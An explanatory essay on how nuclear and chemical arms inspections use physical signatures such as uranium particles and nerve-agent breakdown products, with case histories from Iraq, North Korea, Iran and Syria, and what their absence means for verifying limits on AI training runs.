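# Why AI training lacks the telltale signatures of nuclear and chemical weapons programs, and what that means for cover stories and inspections

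## What is a signature, and what would an AI agreement need to detect?

In arms control, verification means checking whether the parties to an agreement are keeping it. For nuclear and chemical weapons, it has relied heavily on physical traces. Enriching uranium for bombs can leave microscopic particles on surfaces, and making nerve agent can leave residues in pipes and waste. Civilian work rarely or never produces the same traces, so finding one where a government has reported nothing is strong evidence of a secret program. Training a large AI model leaves no known equivalent. It uses the same chips and buildings as ordinary commercial computing, so states that agreed to limit it would have to check on each other without such a trace.

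### How states check on each other

UNIDIR's *Verification for Outer Space Security* (2024), a paper from the UN's institute for disarmament research, divides verification into three phases: monitoring what the parties do, analyzing the results, and judging whether a party has complied. The judgment is often political, because governments consider more than the data when they decide whether to accuse a party. The paper also lists 16 principles that the UN's Disarmament Commission drew up in 1988. Under these principles, evidence should be timely, clear and convincing, and should come from several tools used together, including on-site inspections and "national technical means", the diplomatic term for a state's own remote monitoring through methods such as satellites and signals intelligence.

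The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out nuclear inspections. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, all members except China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept IAEA safeguards on their peaceful nuclear work. Safeguards are technical checks that nobody is diverting nuclear material to weapons or misusing the plants that handle it. The IAEA says they aim to deter the spread of nuclear weapons by detecting misuse early. In 2022, it counted more than 1,300 facilities and other locations under safeguards.

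The system starts with a state declaring what nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors then measure the material, seal containers and install cameras. They also check whether the declared, measured and consumed quantities add up, which is called material accountancy. Anything the state should have reported but did not is "undeclared". The IAEA (2022), in its *Safeguards Glossary*, offers "credible" assurance and accepts that absolute assurance is not possible.

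The equivalent body for chemical weapons is the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, which has 193 member states and carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1997. Its routine resembles the nuclear one. According to WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), the OPCW assesses the declarations that members regularly submit and sends inspectors to declared military and industrial sites to check that the declarations are accurate.

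### Signatures and the weight of evidence

A signature is an observable trace that an activity leaves, such as a particle, a residue, heat or a pattern of network traffic. *Technologies Underlying Weapons of Mass Destruction*, a 1993 study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, treats monitoring as detecting the signatures of a weapon's development, production, deployment or use. A unique signature is one that permitted activity almost never produces, so finding it is strong evidence of a violation.

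Signatures at chemical plants vary in strength. OTA regards a warfare agent in a production-line sample as a clear indicator of weapons work, because these agents have almost no civil uses, although doctors have used nitrogen mustards against cancer and industry uses phosgene and hydrogen cyanide. The substances that remain after an agent has fully broken down are much weaker evidence, since some legitimate commercial chemicals break down into the same substances. However, the full set of breakdown products from a particular production process is distinctive. Inspectors can learn little from plant equipment alone, because many kinds of factory use it.

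Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, explains the difference. It is easiest to use with odds:

**posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio**

Prior odds are the odds that a state is cheating as an analyst sees them before the evidence comes in, and posterior odds are the same odds afterward. The likelihood ratio measures how much more probable the evidence is if the state is cheating than if it is complying:

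**likelihood ratio = P(evidence, if cheating) ÷ P(evidence, if complying)**

A signature is unique if innocent sites rarely produce it, as two invented traces illustrate. The first appears at 50 of every 100 cheating sites and 1 of every 1,000 innocent ones, so it is 500 times as likely at a cheating site. The second appears at 90 of every 100 cheating sites and 60 of every 100 innocent ones, so it is only 1.5 times as likely. If the odds of cheating start at 1 to 20, finding the first trace raises them to 25 to 1, while finding the second raises them only to about 1 to 13. The second trace is nearly worthless as evidence, even though it accompanies cheating more often, because innocent sites often produce it too.

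A signature unique to cheating is strong evidence when found, but it may not appear at every cheating site. The rare trace in this example is missing from half of all cheating sites, so a clean sample only about halves the odds of cheating (0.5 ÷ 0.999). Western intelligence agencies missed a large part of Iraq's nuclear effort before the 1991 Gulf War, even though nuclear material production, according to OTA, offers many signatures and the best chance of catching a secret program.

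Several weak traces can together provide stronger evidence. If they are independent, their ratios multiply, so three traces with a ratio of 2 each have a combined ratio of 8. OTA reasoned similarly about chemical plants, where few single signs are conclusive but a collection of them from many sources may be highly suggestive. However, it is difficult to establish that traces are independent. A factory that handles corrosive chemicals for an innocent product may well have both resistant pipes and special ventilation, and an analyst who counts these as two separate pieces of evidence will overstate the case.

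### Existence, activity, purpose

A signature may help show whether a facility exists, what it is doing, and what the work is for. Evidence on one of these questions can leave the others unanswered, and treaties differ in how many of them inspectors have to settle.

NPT members outside the five nuclear powers may not run unsafeguarded facilities that handle nuclear material, so OTA judged that the discovery of one would probably indicate an illegal weapons program. The main exception is military work that the treaty allows, such as fuel for naval reactors. Outside that exception, inspectors can rely on the facility's existence and need not establish the government's intent.

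At a declared plant, inspectors need to check what the plant is being used for. A research reactor is legal, but its operators could secretly irradiate undeclared uranium in it to make plutonium. One safeguard, which the IAEA uses mainly at research reactors, is to measure the temperature and flow of the coolant, calculate how much power the reactor has produced, and check whether that fits the declared use.

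Identifying a chemical weapons program depends largely on purpose. There are hundreds of times more civilian chemical plants than nuclear facilities, and OTA estimated that a multipurpose plant able to make certain pesticides or flame retardants could switch to making nerve agent within weeks or months. Neither this capability nor possession of the ingredients proves intent, since many of the ingredients are dual-use, with both permitted and forbidden applications. The Convention's text, published by the OPCW, therefore defines a chemical weapon by its intended use. It counts toxic chemicals and their precursors (the substances used to make them) as weapons unless their owner intends them for permitted purposes, such as industry, medicine, research or protection against chemical attack.

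A rule about intentions alone would be hard to enforce, so the drafters also required the types and quantities of chemicals to be consistent with the permitted purpose, which inspectors can check. They also included a quantity in the definition of a chemical weapons production facility, which covers equipment for the final stage of making a chemical that could serve as a weapon and for which the country has no permitted use above one tonne a year. In effect, the drafters looked for a quantity that innocent activity would seldom reach.

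A cover story is an innocent explanation for a site, purchase or activity that could serve a forbidden purpose. It succeeds to the extent that the visible evidence fits the innocent explanation as well as it fits the forbidden purpose.

### Chips, training and inference

An AI model like those behind chatbots consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and the software that uses them. A training run is the computation that sets the parameters, usually by processing huge amounts of data and adjusting them repeatedly. Inference is the use of the trained model, for example to answer a question or write a program. The same AI chips do both. These are processors designed for the arithmetic that AI needs, such as graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Companies install them by the thousands in data centers, which supply electricity, cooling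 and the fast connections that let many chips work as one machine. A workload is the computation that a set of chips is performing at a given time.

Engineers measure the size of a training run in total operations, abbreviated FLOP. The sum is simple:

**total operations = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed actually achieved × seconds**

As a rough illustration, 10,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40 percent of that speed, would carry out about 3 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days. Twice as many chips would take 45 days. The size of a building therefore limits how fast an operator can complete a given run, but it does not show whether the operator has completed it.

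Computing power is the usual candidate for verification. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief from June 2025, gives five reasons: advanced AI needs a great deal of computing power; large installations are physically detectable; chips, unlike data and algorithms, are hard to copy and can be withheld; their capacity can be measured; and production is concentrated, with a single company, TSMC, making roughly 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips. Most of these advantages help with finding and counting hardware, not with learning what it is computing. Tamper-detecting meters could record the power that chips draw and the data that passes between them, but the Board cautions that such devices cannot verify what the chips are computing.

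### A reference agreement, and two ways to break it

How much this matters depends on what an agreement forbids. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) proposes a useful test case in which the United States and China each agree to declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation on covered chips. Runs above that threshold are forbidden unless the state has declared them and allows monitoring. Laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters keep tamper-evident records, and a jointly governed secretariat compares reports of chip use with chip inventories and other monitoring. If something looks wrong, the secretariat can ask for managed access to a site.

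This modest bargain lets both sides keep developing AI and gives each warning of what the other is about to do. Daley assumes that both want such warning, but one side may not if it expects a lead in AI to bring lasting dominance. He also treats the amount of computation as a temporary stand-in for what a model can do. Better algorithms can get more from a training run that stays below the threshold, and some models gain new abilities from extra computation at inference, without a new training run. A real arrangement would also need other countries, since chips and cloud services are spread around the world.

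In *Trust, but P(verify)*, written with James McKeon, Panda (2026) complains that writers on AI often blur two kinds of nuclear verification. IAEA safeguards are used inside a state to verify that its civilian nuclear program is civilian. Under arms control treaties, states check one another's compliance with negotiated limits. Daley's agreement belongs with the treaties because it is a deal between two rivals. But much of what the secretariat would have to examine is commercial industry, which raises problems similar to those of safeguards.

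Whether a training run is legal under this agreement does not depend on the model's purpose. A run for a military model is legal if it is declared and monitored, while an undeclared run above the threshold is a violation even if the model is for medical use. Finding a data center also proves little, because owning one is legal. A large cluster missing from the chip inventory would be suspicious, but the violation is the training run itself. The evidence has to show that particular chips carried out training, that the total computation passed the threshold, and that nobody declared the run.

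A state could cheat in two basic ways. It could train the model at a hidden site, meaning a data center that the other party does not know about. Or it could make hidden use of a known site by running the forbidden training in a declared data center and describing the work as something else, such as inference for paying customers.

Nuclear inspectors already use much the same division. In states under comprehensive safeguards, the IAEA aims to detect the diversion of declared material from declared places, undeclared production at declared places, and undeclared material or activities anywhere else in the country. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found that the early safeguards system, which focused on declared facilities, repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones, although each of the weapons programs involved was discovered or abandoned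 before it produced a bomb. The agency responded in the 1990s by checking whether declarations were complete as well as correct.

The two methods can also be combined. The IAEA gives the example of a route to a bomb that begins with declared spent fuel, continues with secret processing at a declared plant and ends at an undeclared location. A state could likewise take chips from a declared data center to stock a hidden one. It could also divide a training run among several firms, each of which reports only a modest workload. Daley treats finding a secret cluster as a problem of detection and the divided run as a problem of accounting and attribution, because the secretariat may have seen every piece without knowing that the pieces belong together.

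The IAEA plans its inspections around estimates of how long a state would need to turn diverted material into bomb components. The estimates are 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal and up to a year for low-enriched uranium. Under Daley's agreement, the deadline for detection is the end of the training run, because after that the state has a finished model and can copy it.

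## How did nuclear material expose secret programs?

A nuclear bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Neither exists in nature in usable amounts, so a state has to manufacture one or the other, and the plants that do this release small amounts of the material. Since the early 1990s, IAEA inspectors have used these traces to check what governments tell them, sometimes years after the work stopped.

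### Why the plants leave traces

Isotopes are atoms of the same element that differ slightly in weight. Natural uranium is about 99.3 percent uranium-238 and 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. This proportion is nearly the same in every deposit on Earth, and milling, dissolving or heating uranium barely changes it, because isotopes react almost identically. A clearly different proportion therefore means that somebody has enriched the uranium (sorted its atoms by weight) or put it in a reactor. Most power reactors use fuel with 3 to 5 percent uranium-235, while bomb designers prefer about 90 percent. Enrichment also leaves behind depleted uranium, which has less uranium-235 than natural uranium, so inspectors can learn from a plant's waste as well as its product.

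Most modern enrichment plants use centrifuges. Operators turn the uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and spin it in fast rotors that push the heavier atoms outward. One machine separates the isotopes only slightly, so the gas passes through many in sequence. A little escapes whenever workers connect a cylinder, draw a sample or open a machine for repair. The escaped gas reacts with moisture in the air and forms solid particles, often about a thousandth of a millimeter across, which settle on ledges, floors and clothes. According to *Environmental sample analysis*, a page from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, every process emits some material, however tightly its operators seal it. In The Fiji Times, Stephan Vogt, who headed the IAEA's sample laboratory, compared the effect to the splatter from cooking.

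Plutonium forms when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons in a reactor. Operators extract it through reprocessing, in which they cut up the spent fuel, dissolve it in acid and separate the plutonium chemically. The cutting and dissolving release gases such as krypton-85, and some plutonium stays behind in pipes, waste tanks and shielded rooms. Its isotopes show roughly how long the fuel was in the reactor. A short stay yields nearly pure plutonium-239, which suits weapons, and a longer one adds plutonium-240.

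Radioactive decay also dates the separation. One isotope, plutonium-241, has a half-life of 14.3 years and turns into a different element, americium-241. Reprocessing removes the americium, which resets the clock, and from then on it builds up at a known rate. Ignoring the americium's own slow decay, the ratio after *t* years is:

**americium-241 ÷ remaining plutonium-241 = 2^(t ÷ 14.3) − 1**

This gives about 5 percent after one year, 10 percent after two and 16 percent after three. A laboratory can therefore distinguish plutonium separated last year from plutonium separated three years ago, provided the original separation was clean. Uranium has similar clocks, but they run much more slowly.

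Cleaning rarely removes all of this material. A uranium oxide particle a thousandth of a millimeter wide weighs about five trillionths of a gram but contains around ten billion uranium atoms, enough to measure. If a plant has shed a million of these particles and cleaning removes 99.9 percent of them, a thousand remain, and inspectors may need only a few.

### From a cotton cloth to a result

An inspector's kit contains cotton cloths 10 centimeters square. Inspectors can first wipe their own gloves or clothing to check whether they have brought particles in. They then wipe surfaces where dust collects, seal each cloth in its own bag and put the bags in a larger one. The cloths are easy to transport because the particles on them contain too little uranium for anyone to detect its radioactivity.

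Many samples go to a laboratory in Seibersdorf, outside Vienna. According to the IAEA's *Swipe Check*, the staff there analyze about 400 samples a year, using filtered, pressurized air and air showers to prevent contamination. A stray particle from one country could otherwise incriminate another. The IAEA says inspectors have collected about 15,000 samples from more than 450 locations in 84 countries.

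Analysts can dissolve everything on the cloth and measure the average composition, or they can examine the particles one at a time. The first method, bulk analysis, is more sensitive to small total amounts, but an average can hide a rare particle of highly enriched uranium. Suppose a cloth holds 999 particles of natural uranium and one of the same size at 90 percent enrichment. The average is 0.80 percent uranium-235 instead of 0.71, which an analyst might attribute to a trace of reactor fuel. Measuring the particles individually would clearly show that one is bomb-grade.

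The laboratory uses an electron microscope to find particles and identify their elements. IAEA scientists also use it to measure the ratio of americium to plutonium in samples from shielded rooms. A secondary ion mass spectrometer knocks atoms off a single particle and sorts them by weight, giving what the IAEA calls an isotopic fingerprint.

### Four governments and their explanations

Iraq belonged to the NPT, and inspectors visited its declared sites throughout the 1980s. Safeguards still largely missed its secret program, as Allison and Herzog (2025) note in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*. Iraq enriched uranium mainly by electromagnetic separation, which many experts thought obsolete. This method shoots a beam of uranium ions through a magnetic field, where the lighter ions bend more sharply and land in a separate collector. Much of the uranium misses the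 collectors and coats the inside of the machine, so workers have to wash the parts repeatedly, and the process leaves plenty of traces for inspectors to find.

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to disclose its nuclear work, and Iraq denied having an enrichment program. Samples from its main nuclear center contained uranium with an altered mix of isotopes, which no permitted activity there explained. In late June, inspectors photographed trucks carrying huge magnets, used to separate uranium isotopes, away from a military site while Iraqi guards fired warning shots. Iraq admitted to the program on July 7 but said it was peaceful. Isotopic analysis could not test this claim, but documents about bomb design that inspectors seized in September disproved it.

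North Korea's explanation was far more specific, so it was easier to test. In 1992 it told the IAEA that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from damaged fuel rods, in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors took swipe samples at the reprocessing plant and samples of the waste. The americium ratios pointed to several operations, in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The plutonium in the waste also had a different mix of isotopes from the plutonium North Korea presented as its product, although the two should have matched if they came from the same batch of fuel.

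North Korean officials attributed part of the mismatch to waste from a 1975 experiment, but this explanation did not fit the measurements. The IAEA concluded that the country had more plutonium than it had declared, but could not say whether the difference was grams or kilograms. To find out, it asked in February 1993 to inspect two sites that appeared to hold waste. North Korea refused and announced the next month that it would leave the NPT. The samples had disproved the declaration within months, but the IAEA still did not know the quantity of plutonium, which mattered most for judging whether North Korea could build a bomb.

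The crucial site in Iran was a Tehran workshop belonging to the Kalaye Electric company. Iran said in 2003 that workers there had made centrifuge parts but never used nuclear material. It did not let inspectors take swipe samples until August, after it had substantially renovated the building. The samples still contained particles of low-enriched and highly enriched uranium that matched nothing in Iran's declared inventory. In October, Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges with uranium hexafluoride at the workshop between 1998 and 2002.

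Iran said the particles of highly enriched uranium had arrived on second-hand centrifuge components from abroad. This was plausible, since the parts came through the network of A.Q. Khan, the Pakistani metallurgist who sold enrichment technology in secret, but many officials doubted it. The IAEA obtained components from Pakistan and compared the particles on them with those from Iran. In 2005 it reported that the results tended, on balance, to support Iran's account of where most of the highly enriched uranium came from. The same set of swipes had also exposed a false statement by Iran.

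The evidence in Syria was a weaker signature, uranium with natural isotopes. In September 2007, Israeli aircraft destroyed a building in Syria's eastern desert, at a site the IAEA calls Dair Alzour. Syria then cleared the site. When inspectors visited in June 2008, Syria let them take samples but withheld documents and debris, according to the IAEA (2010). Syrian officials said that the building had a missile-related function and that the area lacked the electricity and treated water a reactor would need. The samples contained chemically processed natural uranium, along with graphite and stainless steel, according to a later IAEA summary (2011). Graphite can serve as the core material of a reactor that runs on natural uranium.

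The IAEA (2008) quoted Syria as saying that the "only explanation" for the uranium particles was that they came from the Israeli missiles. Some munitions contain uranium because it is very dense, but manufacturers use depleted uranium, a cheap by-product with less uranium-235 than the Syrian particles had. The Washington Institute, a think tank, said that no country is known to have put natural uranium in a bomb or missile. The IAEA (2009) judged the missile explanation unlikely. The IAEA (2010) added that Syria's declared inventory did not include uranium of this type, so accidental contamination from a declared store was also unlikely.

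None of this proved that the building had been a reactor, but in 2011 the IAEA called that "very likely", and its governing board found Syria in breach of its obligations. Stronger evidence came from samples taken in 2024 at a related location. They contained many processed uranium particles, some of them consistent with converting ore concentrate to uranium oxide (Shetty 2025). The government that took over after Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024 could not explain the particles.

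In July 2026 Syria told the IAEA about a hidden store, where inspectors found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, including 55 tonnes of fuel rods (Zappei, *Syria site infrastructure 'consistent with nuclear reactor'*, 2026). They also saw a large stock of graphite at another location (Axios, *UN inspectors visit undeclared Syrian nuclear sites for first time*, 2026). Excavation at Dair Alzour uncovered a reactor's cooling system. By September the IAEA had resolved its questions, and its board declared that Syria was no longer in breach (Reuters, *IAEA board draws line under past Syrian nuclear activities*, 2026).

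This confirmation came eighteen years after the first samples. The particles were enough to discredit a cover story, but inspectors could not use them to find 73 tonnes of metal behind a wall outside Damascus.

### Adding up the material

Material accountancy addresses quantity, which particles cannot. Inspectors calculate any gap as:

**material unaccounted for = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock**

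The result is rarely exactly zero, because scales and instruments have errors and some material sticks in pipes. To judge whether a gap matters, inspectors use the "significant quantity", which the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* defines as the approximate amount of nuclear material from which the possibility of making a bomb cannot be excluded. It is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. For uranium below 20 percent enrichment, it is 75 kilograms of uranium-235, the amount in about 10 tonnes of natural uranium. Syria's hidden metal therefore came to about seven significant quantities, although Syria would have had to run it through a reactor and reprocess it to get material for a bomb.

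The National Academies' *Clandestine Stocks and Production of Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials*, a chapter in a study by the American scientific academies, gives a simple balance for a plant that makes bomb-grade uranium:

| | Uranium (kg) | Uranium-235 (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium entering | 1,000 | 7.1 |
| Enriched uranium leaving, at 90 percent | 4 | 3.6 |
| Depleted uranium leaving, at 0.35 percent | 996 | 3.5 |

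Suppose the operator hides one of the four kilograms. Total uranium is then short by 1 kilogram in 1,000, which might pass as a weighing error. But uranium-235 is short by 0.9 kilograms out of 7.1, or 13 percent, which is hard to miss. The operator could cover the gap by recording that the depleted uranium contained 0.44 percent uranium-235 instead of 0.35. But the depleted uranium is still in its cylinders, and a laboratory can measure it. To hide a full significant quantity at this plant, the operator would have to falsify the records for about seven tonnes of natural uranium.

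South Africa was a hard test of the method. It built six nuclear weapons in secret, dismantled them and joined the NPT in 1991. In 1993 it disclosed the program and gave the IAEA its history, the names of people who had worked on it and access to any relevant location. Inspectors used the original records to recalculate the enrichment plant's output day by day. The official accounts had understated how much uranium-235 went into the waste, which could have made bomb material appear to be missing. Measurements on some of the 600 waste cylinders supported the recalculation. The IAEA found no sign of a hidden stock, with an uncertainty of less than 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, about 5 percent of the declared amount.

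That accounting was impressive, but the uncertainty was still close to one significant quantity, even in a small program with a cooperative government. In larger programs, even a small percentage error can amount to a lot of material. Researchers can estimate a graphite reactor's lifetime plutonium production from changes in the isotopes of impurities such as titanium, with an error reportedly as low as 2 percent. The US Department of Energy says the graphite reactors at Hanford made 67.4 tons of plutonium, so a 2 percent error would be about 1.3 tons, or nearly 170 significant quantities. Proposals to count AI chips borrow the idea of a balance, though chips should be easier to count because they are discrete objects.

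### What the traces could not settle

Isotopes can show what a plant made, but they seldom show its purpose. An enrichment plant can use the same machines to produce reactor fuel or bomb material, and most of the effort comes early. Of 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235. If an ideal plant kept all 7, it would have to remove about 825 of the other atoms to reach 4 percent, the level of ordinary reactor fuel. It would then have to remove another 140 to reach 20 percent, and only about 27 more to reach 90 percent. Real plants lose some uranium-235, but most of the effort still comes early. A state that has openly built a fuel plant has therefore already done much of the work for a bomb, which helps explain why the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe class nuclear technology as one whose civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart.

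In Syria, too, proof that an undeclared reactor existed was enough to establish a violation, without any judgment about its purpose. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said in September 2026 that the reactor's design was very efficient at producing material for weapons, but that "intentions cannot be judged" (Liechtenstein, 2026, *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says*).

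A particle can also show that uranium was enriched without showing that it was enriched where inspectors found it. Iran's imported parts raised the probability of finding highly enriched particles even if Iran had never made any, so the particles had a lower likelihood ratio as evidence of Iranian enrichment. Inspectors could directly test whether the particles came from the imported parts by comparing them with particles on Pakistani components, but this depended on a third country's willingness to provide those components.

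Inspectors also had to know where to take swipe samples, and intelligence often came before the sampling. A defector and American intelligence helped direct inspectors to Iraq's separators, and American satellite images informed the request to visit North Korea's waste sites. An exiled opposition group drew public attention to Iran's secret enrichment site at Natanz in 2002, before the inquiry reached Kalaye Electric. In Syria, the site had already been bombed when the United States presented its evidence of a reactor in April 2008, two months before inspectors took the first samples.

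Finished material is even harder to find than a working plant. The National Academies judged that a house-size building could hold hundreds of weapons and have so little traffic that satellites would probably miss it. Even without shielding, the radiation is detectable only within about 100 meters. The Academies considered human sources the surest way to locate such a store, and suggested laws to protect people who report violations. Allison and Herzog say that weapon assembly is also hard to observe because it can take place in small laboratories. Inspectors have therefore concentrated on uranium and plutonium production.

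### Iran's uranium since June 2025

Accountancy depends on repeated access, and inspectors in Iran have lost most of theirs. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on June 13, 2025, and the United States struck three of them on June 22. By the end of the month, the IAEA had decided to withdraw its inspectors. The IAEA's June 2026 report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions*, put Iran's enriched uranium at 9,874.9 kilograms on the day the attacks began, including 440.9 kilograms enriched to up to 60 percent. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms of the latter and estimated the other 8. At 60 percent enrichment, about 42 kilograms of uranium contain one significant quantity, so Iran had enough for about ten.

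A year later, the IAEA could not give the size, composition or location of any of Iran's enriched uranium. Its inspectors had returned to some undamaged facilities later in 2025, but they stopped work again when the United States and Israel launched new attacks on February 28, 2026. In the months before the June report they had access only to the Bushehr power station, and Iran had not let them back into any of the sites bombed in 2025. The agency says it has lost "continuity of knowledge", the unbroken record of seals, camera footage and measurements that links today's stock to the last one it verified. It warned Iran in January 2026 that without reports and access it could not rule out that declared material had been diverted. The records would have the same gap whether Iran had moved uranium to a secret site or left it all in place, so the warning does not accuse Iran of diversion.

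Remote monitoring has not replaced inspections. Satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 percent. The vehicles could have been removing uranium, clearing debris or protecting the entrance. Iran had also declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on June 12, 2025, the day before the bombing, and inspectors had planned to visit on the 13th. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reported that in November 2026 the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material. The agency also does not know how many centrifuges Iran has, because it has had no access to the workshops that make them since February 2021.

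Iran says that discussions on monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat of attack (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed*, 2026). On November 19, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed*, 2026).

If inspectors do return, they may be unable to account for all the uranium. Bombs may have buried, scattered or destroyed some of it, so a shortfall would no longer point clearly to diversion, and a government that had removed some could blame the attacks. Swipe samples would help if they picked up 60 percent enriched uranium at a site that Iran had never declared. They would add little at Isfahan or the known enrichment plants, because Iran declared that it made and stored such uranium, and particles do not show how much has been removed.

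## How did residues and precursors expose chemical weapons work?

A nerve agent starts to break down on contact with water, unlike uranium, which keeps its mix of isotopes through any chemical change. Inspectors can still find evidence years later because some of the breakdown products last much longer than the agent, and ordinary industry rarely makes them.

### What a nerve agent leaves behind

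Sarin, VX and several other nerve agents contain a methyl group (one carbon atom with three hydrogens) bonded directly to a phosphorus atom. Most phosphorus-based pesticides lack this bond. Water breaks the weaker bonds in a nerve agent first and leaves the carbon-phosphorus bond intact.

Sarin first breaks down into isopropyl methylphosphonic acid, and VX into ethyl methylphosphonic acid, or EMPA. Each keeps a distinctive part of the original molecule, so an analyst can usually tell which agent was there. Both acids then slowly turn into methylphosphonic acid, which can come from either agent or from some flame retardants, so the evidence weakens with age.

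These compounds can survive for years outdoors. In 1992, investigators collected soil from bomb craters in a Kurdish village that Iraqi aircraft had attacked in 1988. Iraq had denied the attacks, but scientists at Porton Down, the British government's chemical defense laboratory, found breakdown products of a nerve agent and mustard gas in the soil. According to Human Rights Watch, the scientists had never before found such traces of a nerve agent in soil.

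To identify a compound, a laboratory separates the sample into its components and puts them through a mass spectrometer, which breaks up the molecules and weighs the fragments. Analysts compare the pattern with that of a known reference chemical. The OPCW normally sends portions of a sample to at least two laboratories that have passed its proficiency tests, along with clean samples and others that it has spiked. It also keeps a chain of custody, a record of everyone who handles the material.

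Analysts can learn more from the impurities. A batch of nerve agent contains leftover ingredients, by-products and sometimes a stabilizer, and this mixture depends on the production method. After sarin killed dozens of people in the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, UN and OPCW investigators compared its impurities with those in a precursor that Syria had surrendered in 2014. They concluded that the sarin had most likely come from the Syrian stockpile.

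A chemical match does not show who used the weapon, so investigators need other evidence. When investigating a sarin attack on the village of Ltamenah in March 2017, the OPCW's team also looked at the type of munition. The Middle East website Al-Bab (2020) reported that the team named the aircraft model, its air force unit and the base it had flown from.

### Ranking chemicals by their innocent uses

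The Chemical Weapons Convention lists chemicals in three schedules, which determine what countries have to report and how closely inspectors check. Which schedule a chemical falls under depends partly on how dangerous it is and partly on how much legitimate use it has.

| | Legitimate use | Examples | Main quantity rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Little or none | Sarin, VX, mustard gas | A country may hold at most 1 tonne in total |
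| Schedule 2 | Some, but not on a large commercial scale | Thiodiglycol, a mustard gas precursor also used in inks and dyes | Plants report output above 1 kilogram to 1 tonne a year, depending on the chemical |
| Schedule 3 | Large commercial markets | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | Plants report output above 30 tonnes a year |

The schedules are, in effect, a rough guide to likelihood ratios. The ratio is very high for sarin residue in a factory and close to 1 for a tank of a Schedule 3 chemical, which thousands of innocent factories have. Inspectors who find such a tank have to rely on quantities and records. The OPCW planned 200 inspections of the chemical industry for 2025, according to its *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025).

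Precursors are also weaker evidence than an agent's residue, which shows that the agent was present. Precursors show only what a government could have made. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Iraq Chemical Weapons* reports that by early 1998, UN inspectors knew Iraq had obtained enough precursors for about 200 tonnes of VX. Iraq admitted to making only about four. The gap was a good reason to doubt Iraq's account, but it did not prove that Iraq had made the rest.

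Chlorine is not on any of the Convention's schedules, because cities use it to purify water and industry uses it in huge amounts. But the Convention defines chemical weapons by purpose, so chlorine can still count as one. When the OPCW's governing council ordered Syria in 2020 to declare its remaining weapons, it included sarin without qualification but chlorine only if Syria intended it for a forbidden purpose, which laboratory tests on the chlorine cannot show.

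AI chips, like chlorine, have both civilian and military uses. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari write that sarin has no civilian use, while the same cluster of GPUs can train both medical models and cyberweapons. They conclude that AI inspectors would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous, while chemical inspectors could often just check whether a substance was present.

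### VX on Iraqi warheads

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) had to rid Iraq of chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Iraq eventually admitted that it had made VX but said it had never loaded any into weapons. It had blown up 45 special missile warheads itself and buried them in the desert. Iraq said 25 of them had held biological agents and the other 20 a mixture of alcohols.

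UNSCOM had already tested this kind of chemical analysis where the answer was known. In 1997, an American laboratory found VX breakdown products on production equipment and at a dump site that Iraq had pointed out. The dump also contained a VX stabilizer. Iraq accepted these results, which supported its account.

The next results contradicted it. In April and May 1998, UNSCOM sampled 46 fragments of the destroyed warheads, and the same laboratory found VX breakdown products similar to those at the dump. Inter Press Service reported that 11 fragments had them. According to the Acronym Institute, UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, called the finding "utterly unambiguous" and said the compounds could only have come from VX. Iraq dismissed the finding as a fabrication by American scientists, since the laboratory was at a US Army base in Aberdeen, Maryland.

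UNSCOM responded by bringing in other countries. French and Swiss experts joined a team that took fresh samples on July 14, a British minister told Parliament, according to Hansard (1998). Laboratories in both countries examined 40 other fragments of the 20 warheads that had supposedly held alcohol, and the American laboratory tested a second set of 43. The United Nations' *Letter dated 26 October 1998 from the Executive Chairman* (1998) includes the findings:

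| Samples | Nerve agent breakdown products | Breakdown products of a decontaminant |
|---|---|---|
| American, first set | VX products in some samples | None |
| American, second set | None | In five samples |
| French | One sample, from sarin, VX or a related agent | Yes |
| Swiss | None | Yes |

The French chemists added that their one positive result might have come from something else, such as a detergent, but the Americans knew of no commercial product that would explain it. The French also withdrew an earlier report of related compounds in two samples because they could not confirm it.

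The Independent's *Nerve gas trace on Iraqi missile* also took the decontaminant as a sign that the warheads had contained something more dangerous than alcohol, since a container that has held only alcohol doesn't need decontaminating. The French experts suggested that Iraq might have used it on biological agents. Others replied that Iraq claimed to have used different chemicals on those, and that the fragments came from where it said it had buried the chemical warheads.

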